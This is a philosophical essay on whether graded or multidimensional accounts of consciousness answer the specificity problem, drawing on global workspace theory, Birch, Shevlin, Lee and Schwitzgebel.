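# Graded and multidimensional accounts of consciousness as an answer to the specificity problem

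## The specificity problem and the proposal to answer it by degrees

Graded accounts of consciousness place a system, such as an animal, a brain-injured person or a machine, on a scale instead of classing it as conscious or not conscious. Multidimensional accounts place it on several scales, such as the richness of its perception and the unity of its experience. Philosophers and scientists have turned to these accounts partly because the main theories of consciousness come from research on adult humans, and nobody has shown how closely another system must match the human case before a theory applies to it. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin named this the specificity problem.

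Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness. A creature is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that creature, and a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. There is something it is like to smell rotten eggs, for example. The word "consciousness" can also mean being awake or noticing one's surroundings, and these uses cause little dispute when applied to animals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*. Philosophers also distinguish phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning and controlling action. The two may turn out to occur together, but they are different concepts, and the dispute about animals and machines is mostly about phenomenal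 consciousness.

Global workspace theory is among the most influential scientific theories of consciousness, and the specificity problem is easiest to see in it. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988. In his account, the brain contains many specialised processors (for vision, memory, movement, speech and so on) that work mostly unconsciously and locally. A content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of these processors at once. A driver's visual system may register a red light without the driver seeing it consciously. Once the brain broadcasts this information, the driver can brake, remember the light later and mention it to a passenger. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, describe a neural version in which cells with long-range connections, especially dense in the prefrontal cortex,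 do the broadcasting. They hold that a content enters the workspace through ignition, a sudden and self-sustaining spread of activity.

The evidence comes from experiments that keep a stimulus nearly constant while conscious perception of it varies. In masking, for example, researchers flash a picture and follow it quickly with another, so that participants see the first picture on some trials and miss it on others. Participants report whether they saw it, and the researchers compare brain activity between the two sets of trials. Mashour and colleagues report that the two diverge suddenly about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus, when activity on the consciously perceived trials spreads intensely towards the prefrontal and parietal cortex. Birch (2020) points out in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* that this method assumes healthy adults can accurately report their experiences.

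A prior dispute concerns whether a theory of this kind explains phenomenal consciousness or only access. Mashour and colleagues mostly write of "conscious access", and some philosophers think people may have experiences outside the workspace that they cannot report. Birch sets this dispute aside by assuming, for the sake of argument, that in healthy adults all and only the states that enter the workspace are phenomenally conscious. Even then, he argues, nobody could tell directly from the theory whether a bee is conscious.

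### One body of evidence, two descriptions

Stanislas Dehaene, one of the main developers of the neural version, wrote in his 2014 book *Consciousness and the Brain* that "consciousness is just brain-wide information sharing". A few lines later, in a passage reproduced in the SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Dehaene’s global neuronal workspace theory* (2019), he wrote that "the capacity to report is a key feature of a conscious state". The first statement is very abstract, since many animals share information across their brains and a machine could be built to do something similar. The second refers to a capacity that, in its verbal form, only humans have.

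Dehaene's passage is consistent, because it treats the capacity to report as a result of sharing. Once information is available throughout the brain, we can send it to our language processors and name it. But this describes what sharing does in a brain that has language processors. It leaves open whether sharing would be enough for consciousness in a brain without them, which is the case we want to know about.

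The human evidence does not settle whether consciousness requires only that information be widely shared or also the capacity to report it, because the two occur together in healthy adults. Whenever an experimenter has good grounds for calling a trial conscious, the information has spread widely and the participant was also able to report it, so both views predict the same results. Some newer experiments do not ask for a report during the task, and Mashour and colleagues say explicitly that conscious access can occur without overt report. But a participant who makes no report on a given trial could still make one, so these experiments separate consciousness from the act of reporting but not from the capacity to report.

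The problem also arises for features other than report. In humans, the workspace broadcasts information to many consumer systems, which use it for tasks such as planning, reasoning and decision-making. Birch asks whether the network would still suffice for consciousness without verbal report, and whether it would if the ability to think about other people's mental states were lost too. He sees no reason to require the full human set of consumer systems, but he does not want to accept every broadcast network, since very simple robots would then qualify. To determine which consumer systems are dispensable, researchers would already need to know which animals and brain-damaged people are conscious, which is what they wanted to use the theory to find out.

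This is the specificity problem in one theory. Shevlin (2021), in *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem*, argues that most scientific theories of consciousness are hard to apply beyond humans because animals and artificial systems are unlikely to implement the human architecture precisely. One therefore has to choose a level of specificity, meaning how much detail of the human mechanism to keep in the description. This choice can decide whether a system counts as conscious. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), a paper on global workspace theory and language agents, points out that the less a conscious system has to resemble the human brain, the easier it is for an AI system to be conscious. The problem was still open in 2026. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which compares many views about when to attribute consciousness, notes that versions of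 global workspace theory differ in how coarse or fine their requirements are. The paper works with what distinguishes the theory in general from its rivals, which is also a choice to describe it coarsely.

### Birch's dilemma of demandingness

Birch's dilemma of demandingness is a reason to doubt that more human data will eventually determine the right level. Birch argues against the strategy of building a complete theory of human consciousness and then taking it "off the shelf" to settle disputes about animals. This strategy requires a sufficient condition, a set of features whose presence guarantees consciousness.

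Suppose the sufficient condition is strong, requiring a healthy human brain with its whole broadcast network intact. This condition is well supported because people who meet it can tell us what they experience. But no other animal meets it, because none has the full human network. This doesn't show that other animals are not conscious, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. On what Birch calls the cautious interpretation of global workspace theory, nothing follows about a being that has less than the full network. He contrasts this with an ambitious interpretation, on which any global workspace is evidence of consciousness. That interpretation can apply to other animals, but it brings back the question of which features make something a global workspace of the right kind.

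The condition could instead be weak. Birch's example is the neuroscientist Björn Merker's theory that mechanisms in the midbrain, an evolutionarily ancient region below the cortex, suffice for experience. Barron and Klein have applied the theory to insects, arguing that a structure called the central complex models the moving animal in its surroundings, as the midbrain does in us. The theory could therefore cover a wide range of animals, but the human evidence for it is thin. Merker relied heavily on children with hydranencephaly, who are born with severe damage to the cortex. He interviewed their carers and went through thousands of the carers' emails, and he found that the children turned towards objects and seemed to recognise people they knew. Critics reply that these children have some cortex left, which might account for whatever experience they have. They also point to blindsight,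 in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex may deny seeing anything in part of the visual field and still do better than chance when made to guess what is there. These people's midbrains are intact, so if we believe what they say, an intact midbrain is not enough for conscious vision.

The difficulty is general, on Birch's account. As the condition gets weaker it covers more animals, but the evidence that it suffices has to come from people who lack the stronger features, and those are largely people who cannot report their experiences. So the evidence runs out in the region where we need it. This seems to me the more worrying half of the problem, since the specificity problem alone might look like a gap that a few clever experiments could fill. (Birch's own response is to stop looking for sufficient conditions and search for abilities that conscious perception seems to assist.)

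### Four responses

Shevlin surveys four ways of answering the specificity problem, which the blog post SelfAwarePatterns' *The specificity problem* sets out with his objections.

Until evidence shows otherwise, conservatives treat all or most of the capacities that accompany the mechanism in humans as essential. For global workspace theory, these would include deliberation, self-awareness and verbal report. This keeps conservatives at the well-supported end of Birch's dilemma, but it means that only humans, and perhaps a few other species, count as conscious. A strict requirement of verbal report would exclude human infants as well. These exclusions fit poorly with informed opinion. The New York Declaration of 2024, which over 500 scientists and philosophers signed within weeks, claims strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds. Conservatives also infer more than the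 human evidence supports, because the experiments suggest that the full set of human capacities is sufficient for consciousness, while conservatives treat it as necessary.

Liberals, by contrast, describe the mechanism as generally as they can, so that any system with the right broad dynamics counts as conscious. This is attractive because it treats the theory as a theory of consciousness and not merely of human brains, and it avoids privileging details that may be accidents of our evolution. Shevlin's counterexample is a group of computers that synchronize their clocks using the Network Time Protocol. The group shares information across the whole system in an extremely simple way, and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious.

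A liberal could add requirements until the computers no longer qualify. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, thinks this move is often illegitimate. She discusses a network of two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace, which meets the functional criteria of global workspace theory. Defenders of the theory generally resist calling such a network conscious. In her view, if they add a minimum size or a rule that only biological systems qualify, and the addition explains nothing else, they are only avoiding an unwelcome result. Albantakis has a stake in the dispute, since she works on integrated information theory, a rival whose proponents accept that some very simple systems are minimally conscious. But her objection doesn't depend on that theory, because a cut-off chosen to exclude a case gives no independent reason for excluding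 it.

Incrementalists hold that systems are conscious to a greater or lesser extent as they match the theory more or less closely, so they do not choose a cut-off. A crow, for example, might be conscious to a considerable extent without having everything that humans have. A small difference in mechanism then makes a small difference to how conscious a system is, whereas conservatives and liberals both need a point at which a small difference decides whether it is conscious at all. The main objection is the common intuition that consciousness is either present or absent, however faint or simple it may be. Albantakis shares this intuition. She accepts that the richness of experience could vary widely among infants and patients with severe brain damage, but insists that "it either feels like something to be that system or it does not". She grants that these cases fall into a grey zone for existing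 criteria, but sees this as a fault in the criteria.

Rejectionists, the best known of whom is the philosopher Peter Carruthers, say there is no fact of the matter about whether systems unlike us are conscious. This would explain why the right level of specificity is so hard to find, since there wouldn't be one. The view is also hard to refute. According to SelfAwarePatterns, Shevlin rejects it but admits that he has no adequate reply. The main objection is that the view is strange, because someone who wonders whether a lobster feels anything when it is boiled assumes the question has an answer, even if nobody can discover it.

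SelfAwarePatterns suggests that incrementalism and rejectionism are the same position in different words. The two views do overlap, since both camps can agree on every detail of a lobster's nervous system and both deny that those details settle whether it is conscious with a plain yes or no. But the incrementalist says that the lobster is conscious to some extent, while the rejectionist says that this claim is neither true nor false. The difference matters to anyone who thinks that even a little suffering counts morally.

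The graded proposals develop incrementalism. Some keep its single scale. Others replace the scale with a profile, as in the five dimensions of animal consciousness that Birch proposed with Schnell and Clayton. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Birch and his co-authors judge it very unlikely that researchers will ever agree on one sliding scale from less to more conscious, and they think profiles a more realistic goal. (Shevlin himself prefers a fifth course that combines theory with behavioural signs, and it is also possible to keep several levels of specificity in play and attach a probability to each.)

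### Dissolving or relocating the problem

A graded proposal dissolves Shevlin's specificity problem if none of its answers depends on an undecided level of specificity. It relocates the problem if the same choice is left undecided at another step, such as deciding what to measure or how much weight to give each measurement.

Suppose an incrementalist scores a monkey against the human workspace by listing five consumer systems: verbal report, planning, reasoning, decision-making and the ability to think about others' mental states. If the monkey has only planning, reasoning and decision-making, it scores three out of five. A second incrementalist treats those three as a single system for the flexible control of action, so her list has only three entries and the same monkey scores one out of three. A third counts only whether information reaches the whole brain and gives the monkey the maximum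 score. They agree on every fact about the monkey, but their scores differ because they describe the human mechanism more or less finely. Incrementalists introduced the scale to avoid having to decide how finely to describe that mechanism, but they still have to decide this when they choose what to score.

Some answers stay the same when the list changes. Suppose that a frog has decision-making and none of the other four systems. The monkey then has everything the frog has and more. As long as an extra system never lowers a score, the monkey will match the human workspace at least as well as the frog does, whatever the level of specificity. This claim is much weaker than a score of three out of five. It leaves open how far apart the two animals are and whether the frog is conscious.

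## Deciding what comes in degrees

The monkey's score of three out of five measures how much of the human workspace it has. An incrementalist who wants to conclude that the monkey is partly conscious still has to say what "partly conscious" means, and people use phrases like this to mean at least six different things.

| What "partly conscious" might mean | Example | Is there something it is like to be this individual? |
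| --- | --- | --- |
| Less rich experience | A woman lying in a dark, quiet room has fewer and duller experiences than she had at a street market that morning | Yes |
| A lower clinical level of wakefulness | A patient coming round from an anaesthetic opens his eyes only when a nurse speaks to him | The level alone does not settle it |
| Less of the property itself | A mouse has a smaller amount of whatever makes humans conscious | Yes, if the amount is above zero |
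| In-betweenness indeterminacy | A jellyfish's nervous system lies in a grey area between those that are enough for consciousness and those that are not | Neither determinately true nor determinately false |
| Kind indeterminacy | A robot has one of two properties that always go together in humans, and nothing in our use of the word "conscious" decides which of them it refers to | Yes if the word refers to the property the robot has, no if it refers to the other |
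| Partial belief | A doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that an unresponsive patient is conscious | There may be a definite answer that the doctor does not know |

Partial belief is the easiest of these to mistake for something else. Suppose the doctor treats her 30% confidence that the patient is conscious as a measure of how conscious he is. She might conclude that he can feel only faint pain and give him less pain relief than usual. But if he is conscious, his pain could be as bad as anyone's, whatever her estimate. The philosopher Andrew Lee points out in *The Light & the Room* that people sometimes call coma patients "borderline conscious" when they mean only that nobody knows whether the patients are conscious.

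Lee argues that a poorer experience need not involve less consciousness. Experiences could vary in intensity or complexity without consciousness itself coming in degrees, just as trees vary in height, age and number of leaves without any tree being more of a tree than another. Someone whose experience is vague is still definitely conscious. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) gives the example of picturing a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles. The image is vague, but there is definitely something it is like to have it.

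Having very little consciousness is different from being a borderline case of consciousness. As Lee puts it, even the dimmest light is on. A mouse with a tiny amount of consciousness would definitely feel something, so if it were in pain, its suffering would need to be considered. If a jellyfish is a borderline case, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that it feels anything. Schwitzgebel defends the existence of such cases against philosophers who find them inconceivable. He compares them with a man who is going bald, since there is no single hair whose loss makes him bald.

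Kind indeterminacy can arise even when nothing is near a boundary. On Earth, the amount of matter in a bag of flour and the pull of gravity on it go together, so shoppers never have to choose which one they mean by "weight". If an astronaut takes the bag to the Moon, the amount of matter stays the same and the pull drops. Whether the bag still weighs the same depends on which property we mean, though both have definite values. Papineau and Birch have argued that "conscious" may be indeterminate in this way. A jellyfish that evolved a much more centralised nervous system would leave the grey area. But the robot in the table already has all of one property and none of the other, so giving it more of what it has would not settle whether it is conscious.

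The incrementalist claims that the monkey is less conscious than we are. A score of three out of five doesn't establish this, because someone else could take the same score as grounds for moderate credence that the monkey is fully conscious, or for treating it as a borderline case.

### What clinical levels measure

Medicine seems to already have a scale, since doctors routinely speak of a patient's level of consciousness. McKilliam (2020), in *What is a global state of consciousness?*, traces the scientific notion of a level to clinical tools such as the Glasgow Coma Scale. On this scale, doctors score a patient's eye opening, movement and speech separately, then add up the scores. The standard total runs from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully responsive). Newer versions also take account of the pupils.

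Very different patients can have the same total on the Glasgow Coma Scale. A man who opens his eyes spontaneously and obeys every instruction but makes no sound scores 4 for his eyes, 6 for movement and 1 for speech, a total of 11. A woman who opens her eyes when spoken to, utters odd words and reaches towards a painful pressure but follows no instructions also scores 11, with 3 for her eyes, 5 for movement and 3 for speech. The man may be silent only because he has a breathing tube. The total helps doctors judge how serious an injury is, but the scores are for behaviour, and nobody has shown that their sum measures an amount of consciousness.

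In their 2016 paper *Are There Levels of Consciousness?*, the philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen argued that being conscious does not come in degrees, and that global states of consciousness do not fall into a single order from lower to higher. A global state is an organism's overall conscious condition, such as alert wakefulness, dreaming, light anaesthesia or coma. A dreamer may have vivid visual experiences but be cut off from her surroundings, while a lightly sedated patient may have dull experiences but be able to answer questions. Ranking the two on a single scale would require a way to weigh vividness against responsiveness, and it is hard to see what that would be based on. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen therefore proposed that global states differ along several dimensions.

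McKilliam develops this proposal, first asking what a "level" could be. It can't be wakefulness, because dreamers are asleep but conscious, and patients in a vegetative state have sleep-wake cycles although doctors usually take them to be unconscious. It probably isn't the range of a person's current experience either, since experienced meditators may be highly alert while experiencing very little. Defining it as the vividness of a person's clearest experience would make a vegetative patient with one extremely vivid pain as conscious as a healthy person who is wide awake.

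A more promising candidate is the range of things a person can experience. McKilliam objects that this omits what people can do with their experiences. If a treatment restored a patient's full range of experience but left her unable to direct her attention or guide her actions, her doctors would not consider the treatment complete. Dream researchers similarly distinguish lucid dreams from ordinary ones mainly by how much control the dreamer has.

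McKilliam also rejects the view that a global state is just the sum of a person's experiences at a time. Snorkelling over a coral reef feels very different from queueing in a government office, yet a person doing either is in the same state of alert wakefulness. Conversely, someone who dreams that she has woken up is in a different global state from someone awake, but may have experiences she can't tell apart from waking ones. So he takes a global state to be one that determines which of a creature's consciousness-related capacities are currently available to it. A creature can have a capacity that is temporarily unavailable, as when someone who knows how to bake cookies is asleep. The consciousness-related capacities concern the range and quality of what the creature can experience, how it can direct its attention, and which cognitive systems can use the contents of its experience.

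This account seems to me a clear improvement on levels for human patients, but it is of limited use for the specificity problem. McKilliam counts a capacity as consciousness-related only if we cannot specify it without mentioning consciousness. The capacity to see colours, in his sense, is the capacity to have conscious experiences of colour, so doing better than chance on a colour test is not enough. To find out whether a bee has this capacity, we would already need to know whether the bee is conscious.

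*Just aware enough* (2026) applies the same reasoning to artificial systems. It compares their awareness dimension by dimension rather than overall, so a system can be sophisticated in one respect and minimal in another. Because it compares capabilities, even an impressive profile would leave open whether there is something it is like to be the system. The paper also accepts that any such framework must balance abstraction and specificity, which is Shevlin's difficulty in different terms.

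### Lee's analysis

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen's point about clinical states could be correct even if consciousness comes in degrees. McKilliam, who agrees with them that it does not, compares being conscious with being coloured. A drab shirt is as much a coloured thing as a bright one, and likewise a being either has some experience or has none. But the same is true of mass. A feather has mass as definitely as a truck does, yet the truck has more of it. So the comparison with colour shows that a being either is conscious or is not, but it leaves open whether some conscious beings have more consciousness than others.

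Lee uses mass to answer the objection from determinacy, which is that consciousness can't come in degrees because everything either has it or lacks it. Everything either has mass or lacks it, yet mass comes in degrees, so a property can come in degrees without having borderline cases.

On his own analysis, to be more conscious than another being is to have "more of whatever consciousness is". Here he uses "consciousness" to mean subjectivity, which is what makes a being feel some way at all, as distinct from the particular way it feels. He compares subjectivity to the light in a room, and the way a being feels to the whole illuminated room and its contents. It makes sense to ask whether the light is brighter in one room than in another, but it is much less clear what it would mean for the way one being feels to be greater than the way another feels.

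The metaphor also gives a test for proposed scales of consciousness. A scale must give zero to everything that isn't conscious. The size of the room fails this test because a dark room has a size too, so a being with no experience would have a positive degree of consciousness, which is absurd.

The incrementalist's score from the previous section fails this test unless she adds something to it. A chess computer that plans its moves would score one out of five for planning. Either the computer is slightly conscious, or something with no consciousness can score one, in which case the scores don't measure degrees of consciousness. She could reply that consciousness begins only above two, but that brings back the cut-off the scale was supposed to make unnecessary.

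Another objection is that if consciousness varies in several respects, we can't rank beings as more or less conscious. Lee replies that size, health and athleticism all have several dimensions and still come in degrees. We may be unable to say whether a sprinter or a marathon runner is more athletic, but both are more athletic than someone who gets out of breath on the stairs. He grants that consciousness might be like this, so that it is sometimes indeterminate which of two beings is more conscious. He also suspects that some critics confuse the way a being feels, which obviously varies in countless respects, with subjectivity, which may vary in only one or two.

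The remaining objection is semantic. "There is slightly something it is like to be a crab" is barely acceptable English, and some conclude that "more conscious than" makes no sense either. Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, reply that "conscious" sometimes works as a minimal-standard gradable adjective, like "bent". A rod is bent if it has any bend at all, and some rods are more bent than others. "Tall" works differently, because someone can be taller than her brother without being tall.

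If "conscious" works like "bent", any amount of consciousness above zero is enough to make a creature conscious, which would explain why people have the strong intuition that a creature is either conscious or not. This reading also agrees with Lee's test, because anything that is more conscious than something else must itself be conscious. A semantic argument can show at most that it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others, and this is the conclusion that Lee and Mankowitz draw.

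### Three theories, three quantities

Lee (2023) argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, but that most theories imply it does. To apply his analysis to a theory, we ask what the theory identifies with consciousness and whether a being can have more or less of it.

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is the most straightforward case because it provides a number. On this theory, a being with more integrated information, written as the Greek letter phi, is more conscious. Phi measures how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. Roughly, it is how much the system's causal structure would change if one cut the system at its weakest point. The sensors in a digital camera register a lot of information, but each works independently, so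 cutting the chip in two would change nothing and its phi is zero.

Phi passes Lee's test as the quantity that comes in degrees only when it is the phi of a system that exceeds the phi of every overlapping system. Proponents restrict consciousness to such systems, so part of a brain can have positive phi without being a separate conscious being.

Global workspace theory has no agreed measure of how conscious a being is. Lee classes it as a container theory, on which being conscious consists in having a global workspace, and the contents of the workspace determine what the experience is like. A person who is thinking about more things is therefore not more conscious. For consciousness to come in degrees, beings would have to differ in how much of a workspace they have. This could mean how many systems receive the broadcast, how long the broadcast lasts, or how strongly it influences what the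 being does.

*A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) introduces several measurable quantities, including "mediation" and "routed breadth". According to the paper, if consciousness is nothing more than access, how reliably phenomenal experience is present should rise and fall with these quantities.

 

The prediction covers unreported experience because the paper treats speech as only one possible output of a workspace. But it holds only if researchers include all the relevant nonverbal outputs, and calling them "relevant" leaves open Birch's question about which consumer systems matter. The paper also concedes that mediation alone cannot establish that a state is phenomenally conscious.

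Schwitzgebel thinks that consciousness rests on something graded, such as how widely the brain shares information, and that a being is conscious if it has enough of this. Baldness works the same way, with hair as its graded basis. On Lee's analysis, by contrast, a jellyfish that shares a little information is a little conscious if consciousness simply is the sharing of information. If consciousness is having enough sharing, the same jellyfish may be a borderline case or not conscious at all. Both views are compatible with everything we could learn about the jellyfish's nerves. So before a workspace theorist can infer degrees of consciousness from a graded mechanism, they have to decide whether the theory identifies consciousness with an amount of sharing or with a sufficient amount.

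On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the creature represents itself as being in that state. Someone who consciously sees a red light has a visual representation of the light and also represents her own seeing. For these theories, Lee identifies subjectivity with the special kind of awareness a creature has of its own states. A creature aware of more of its states would have a richer experience, but to be more conscious it would need to have that awareness to a greater degree. Consciousness may come in degrees on this theory if a creature's representation of its own seeing can be stronger or weaker, but not if the creature simply has the representation or lacks it. The general theory is compatible with either view.

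### Whether the level of specificity has to come first

Lee starts from a theory's account of what consciousness is and works out what having more of it would be. He acknowledges that since we don't yet know what consciousness is, we can't be sure whether some beings are more conscious than others. But even knowing the correct theory would not be enough if it still allowed several descriptions of its mechanism.

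Suppose global workspace theory is correct, and compare a rat with a warehouse robot. The robot sends each sensor reading to forty subsystems that control its motors and battery. The rat's brain broadcasts to ten systems, including those for memory, planning and evaluating rewards. If consciousness is system-wide broadcasting, and more broadcasting means reaching more systems, the robot is more conscious than the rat. If consciousness is broadcasting to systems for memory, planning and evaluation, the rat reaches all three and the robot reaches none, so the robot scores zero and by Lee's test isn't conscious at all.

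So the choice of description reverses the order of the rat and the robot, and it also decides whether the robot is on the scale at all. Incrementalists still have to say which beings are conscious, because they have to say where zero is. This choice makes a large difference even on a scale, since it moves the robot from the top of the comparison to the bottom. Incrementalists might hope that it matters less because a being close to zero is only slightly conscious whichever side of the line it falls on, but that doesn't account for so large a change.

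Higher-order theories face the same difficulty. If representing one's own mental states requires thoughts that use concepts such as "seeing" and "believing", then human infants and most animals probably score zero. If it requires only an internal signal of how reliable a perception is, then many animals score above zero, and so might a robot that checks its own cameras for errors. We can't say how much higher-order awareness a dog has until we know which of these counts.

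Integrated information theory is an exception, or close to one. Its proponents state how to calculate phi, and the calculation covers the choice between describing a system as, say, individual neurons or groups of neurons, because one picks the description on which integrated information is greatest. Someone who accepts the theory therefore has no undecided level of specificity left. They also have to accept its results, which include almost no consciousness in conventional digital computers, however intelligent the software. (Nobody can calculate phi exactly for a whole brain, because the number of ways of cutting it up is far too large, but this is a practical obstacle.)

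Phi's exact definition removes the choice here, and the fact that phi comes in degrees doesn't contribute. An equally exact theory on which consciousness was all-or-nothing would settle the robot's case just as well. A workspace theorist who defined "workspace" that precisely would have no specificity problem, but she would have to justify her definition, and the human evidence fits several definitions.

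## Whether consciousness can be neither present nor absent

An incrementalist could call a jellyfish a borderline case, with no determinate answer to whether it feels anything, instead of saying that it is slightly conscious. But many philosophers doubt that consciousness has borderline cases. They can imagine a jellyfish with faint experiences and a jellyfish with none, but nothing in between. Schwitzgebel argues that borderline cases very probably exist, even though we cannot imagine them and do not yet know which animals they are.

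He starts from the possible answers to the question of which systems are conscious. Eliminativists say that nothing is, and panpsychists say that everything is, down to single electrons. Anyone who thinks that some systems are conscious and others are not has two options left. There may be a sharp boundary, so that one species of toad is just sophisticated enough to be conscious while a nearly identical species is not. Or there may be a grey zone, so that dogs are definitely conscious, sponges are definitely not, and some animals in the middle are neither. The zone might contain only jellyfish and their relatives, or it might stretch from jellyfish to lizards. These four answers cover every possibility, so someone who rejects three of them has to accept the fourth. (A conscious system here is one that is sometimes conscious, so a person in dreamless sleep still qualifies.)

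### Panpsychism and eliminativism

Schwitzgebel thinks the truth about consciousness will conflict with common sense somewhere, so he does not reject panpsychism and eliminativism just because few people believe them. He argues that most people who hold these views still have to choose between a sharp boundary and a grey zone. If a single electron is conscious, a panpsychist has to say whether a pair of electrons is a further conscious system, and whether a random scatter of particles across the galaxy is another. If the answer is always yes, then with about 10^80 particles in the observable universe, each particle in your body would belong to something like 10^(10^79) conscious systems. Most panpsychists would rather say that a brain forms a conscious subject and a heap of sand does not, and they then have to say whether the line between such combinations is sharp.

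Eliminativists usually object to a philosophical concept of consciousness, one that involves something immaterial or a self that can't be mistaken about its own states. Schwitzgebel offers them a substitute, quasi-consciousness. It is whatever natural property is present in the clear cases, such as feeling a pinch, and absent from the clear non-cases, such as the processes that keep us balanced as we walk. If several properties fit, he picks the one most useful to science. Quasi-consciousness, too, has either a sharp boundary or a grey zone. An eliminativist could avoid this choice by denying that any natural property fits the examples, but she would then have to explain why the clear cases seem to have so much in common.

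### Against a sharp boundary

Schwitzgebel thinks that consciousness has a grey zone, as baldness does. Being equal to four has no grey zone, since a three followed by a decimal point and a billion nines is definitely not four. He thinks consciousness has a grey zone on almost every scientific theory. Workspace theorists, for example, have no reason to pick an exact number of systems that must receive a broadcast, or an exact duration for the broadcast. Some other theorists look for flexible learning, or for the ability to associate two events separated by a delay, and these abilities also vary smoothly between species and over an animal's development.

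Consciousness could depend on a graded property and still have a sharp boundary. Mass is graded, but the category "more than one kilogram" has an exact cut-off because we chose one. Nobody has chosen a cut-off for consciousness, so an exact one would have to come from nature. Defenders of a sharp boundary have suggested two ways this could happen.

Consciousness might appear in a sudden transition, as when water freezes or an overloaded beam snaps. A workspace might grow steadily without consciousness until one last connection made the whole system conscious. Schwitzgebel points out that even these transitions are not perfectly sharp, since water takes time to freeze and a snapping beam passes briefly through intermediate states. Someone who thinks borderline consciousness is impossible can't allow it even for a millisecond, so they need a sharper boundary than any ordinary brain process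 has.

He then asks what else changes when consciousness appears. We notice water freezing because many of its properties change together, so that you can suddenly rest a coin on the surface or cut out a block. If consciousness appeared like this, we would expect many mental abilities and patterns of brain activity to change at the same moment. A lot does change when we wake up, but waking is not the start of consciousness, because we were often dreaming beforehand. People report dreams from both main kinds of sleep, so the switch between those isn't the boundary either. Under general anaesthesia, different brain networks can change at different times. Researchers have found no sudden jump in abilities between neighbouring species, and no moment in a fetus's development when everything changes at once.

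A defender could reply that consciousness switches on while almost nothing else changes. This fits the evidence, but it makes consciousness nearly epiphenomenal, with hardly any effects. It also undermines the theories the defender started from. If consciousness is the sharing of information, it can't change completely while the sharing stays almost the same. And since researchers detect consciousness through people's reports, task performance and brain activity, they couldn't expect to detect such a change.

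Schwitzgebel's argument is strong against anyone who accepts a theory like global workspace theory. It is weaker against someone who doubts that we can learn much from behaviour and nerve cells about when consciousness begins, although that person has to accept the problems of near-epiphenomenalism. The argument is compatible with the evidence for ignition. Schwitzgebel accepts that sudden transitions may be typical in human brains, but his opponents need them to occur without exception, in every species and at every stage of development.

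The other suggestion is that consciousness begins with a minimal speck of experience, which Schwitzgebel calls a "luminous penny". Having one cent is definitely different from having no money, even though it makes almost no difference to what you can buy. Similarly, we can imagine a visual field shrinking to a tiny grey dot, which then disappears. A speck of experience would have very small effects, so we would not expect a dramatic change when it appeared or disappeared. In this way, consciousness could also come in degrees, as Lee thinks it may, without having borderline cases.

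Schwitzgebel objects that it is hard to say which animal would have only the speck. A lizard can see a great deal, so if it is conscious, we would expect it to have fairly detailed visual experiences. The same goes for ants and snails. Finding something simple enough might take us down to something like a thermostat, which is close to panpsychism. The alternative is that an animal with rich senses has only a single dot of experience, which seems odd. Shevlin suggested a compromise to Schwitzgebel, in which consciousness starts at a somewhat larger amount, a "luminous nickel". Schwitzgebel replies that this compromise has the problems of both views in a milder form.

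The objection depends on the assumption that a conscious animal's experience roughly matches what its senses can do. Blindsight is a reason to doubt this. A lizard might use nearly all of its visual information without consciously seeing anything, and feel only a vague hunger. So the luminous penny remains possible, but its defenders have no independent evidence for it and must still explain why the first speck of experience appears exactly where it does.

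### Whether we must be able to imagine a borderline case

The case for a grey zone consists mainly of problems for the alternatives. The case against is that a borderline state seems inconceivable. *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Michael Tye, describes the usual reaction that if we cannot decide whether a creature is conscious, the problem lies in our limited access to its mind and not in the mind itself.

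Michael Antony turned this reaction into an argument in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague* (2008). He set out four conditions for conceiving borderline cases of anything and argued that the concept of a conscious state fails some of them. To conceive of borderline baldness, we imagine a row of men, each with slightly less hair than the last. For consciousness, we would need something that varies along the row as hair does. Having a point of view won't work, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. The number of connected neurons won't work either, because the concept leaves open whether consciousness depends on neurons, which is why someone who believes in immaterial souls can have the same concept as a materialist.

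In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), Antony argued that if our concept of consciousness is sharp and correct, then the common theories that identify consciousness with a complex brain state or a complex functional organisation are false. These would include global workspace theory, at least on the reading that identifies consciousness with having a workspace.

Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, reaches a similar conclusion but thinks Antony's conditions don't work. Simon says the conditions as worded are so weak that even "conscious" can meet them. If Antony instead means that some quantity must explain which cases are clear and which are borderline, the conditions may be strong enough to exclude ordinary vague words, perhaps even "bald".

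Simon instead proposes that every borderline case must have a positive characterization, a description that puts a competent speaker in a position to see why the case is borderline. Among ordinary European men, "is 5 feet 10 inches" is a positive characterization of a borderline case of "tall", but "is a borderline case of 'tall'" is not, because it only asserts that the case is borderline. He combines this with the claim that zombies, creatures physically identical to us but with no experience, are conceivable. If they are, even someone who fully understood the word "conscious" could not work out from the physical facts alone that anything is conscious.

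If "broadcasts its signals to half of its brain" were a positive characterization of borderline consciousness, anyone who understood the word "conscious" and knew that a fish fitted this description could work out that the fish was a borderline case. Since a borderline case is not definitely a zombie, they could conclude from physical facts that not everything is definitely a zombie. We can't reach that sort of conclusion if zombies are conceivable. The same reasoning rules out every other physical or functional description as a positive characterization of borderline consciousness.

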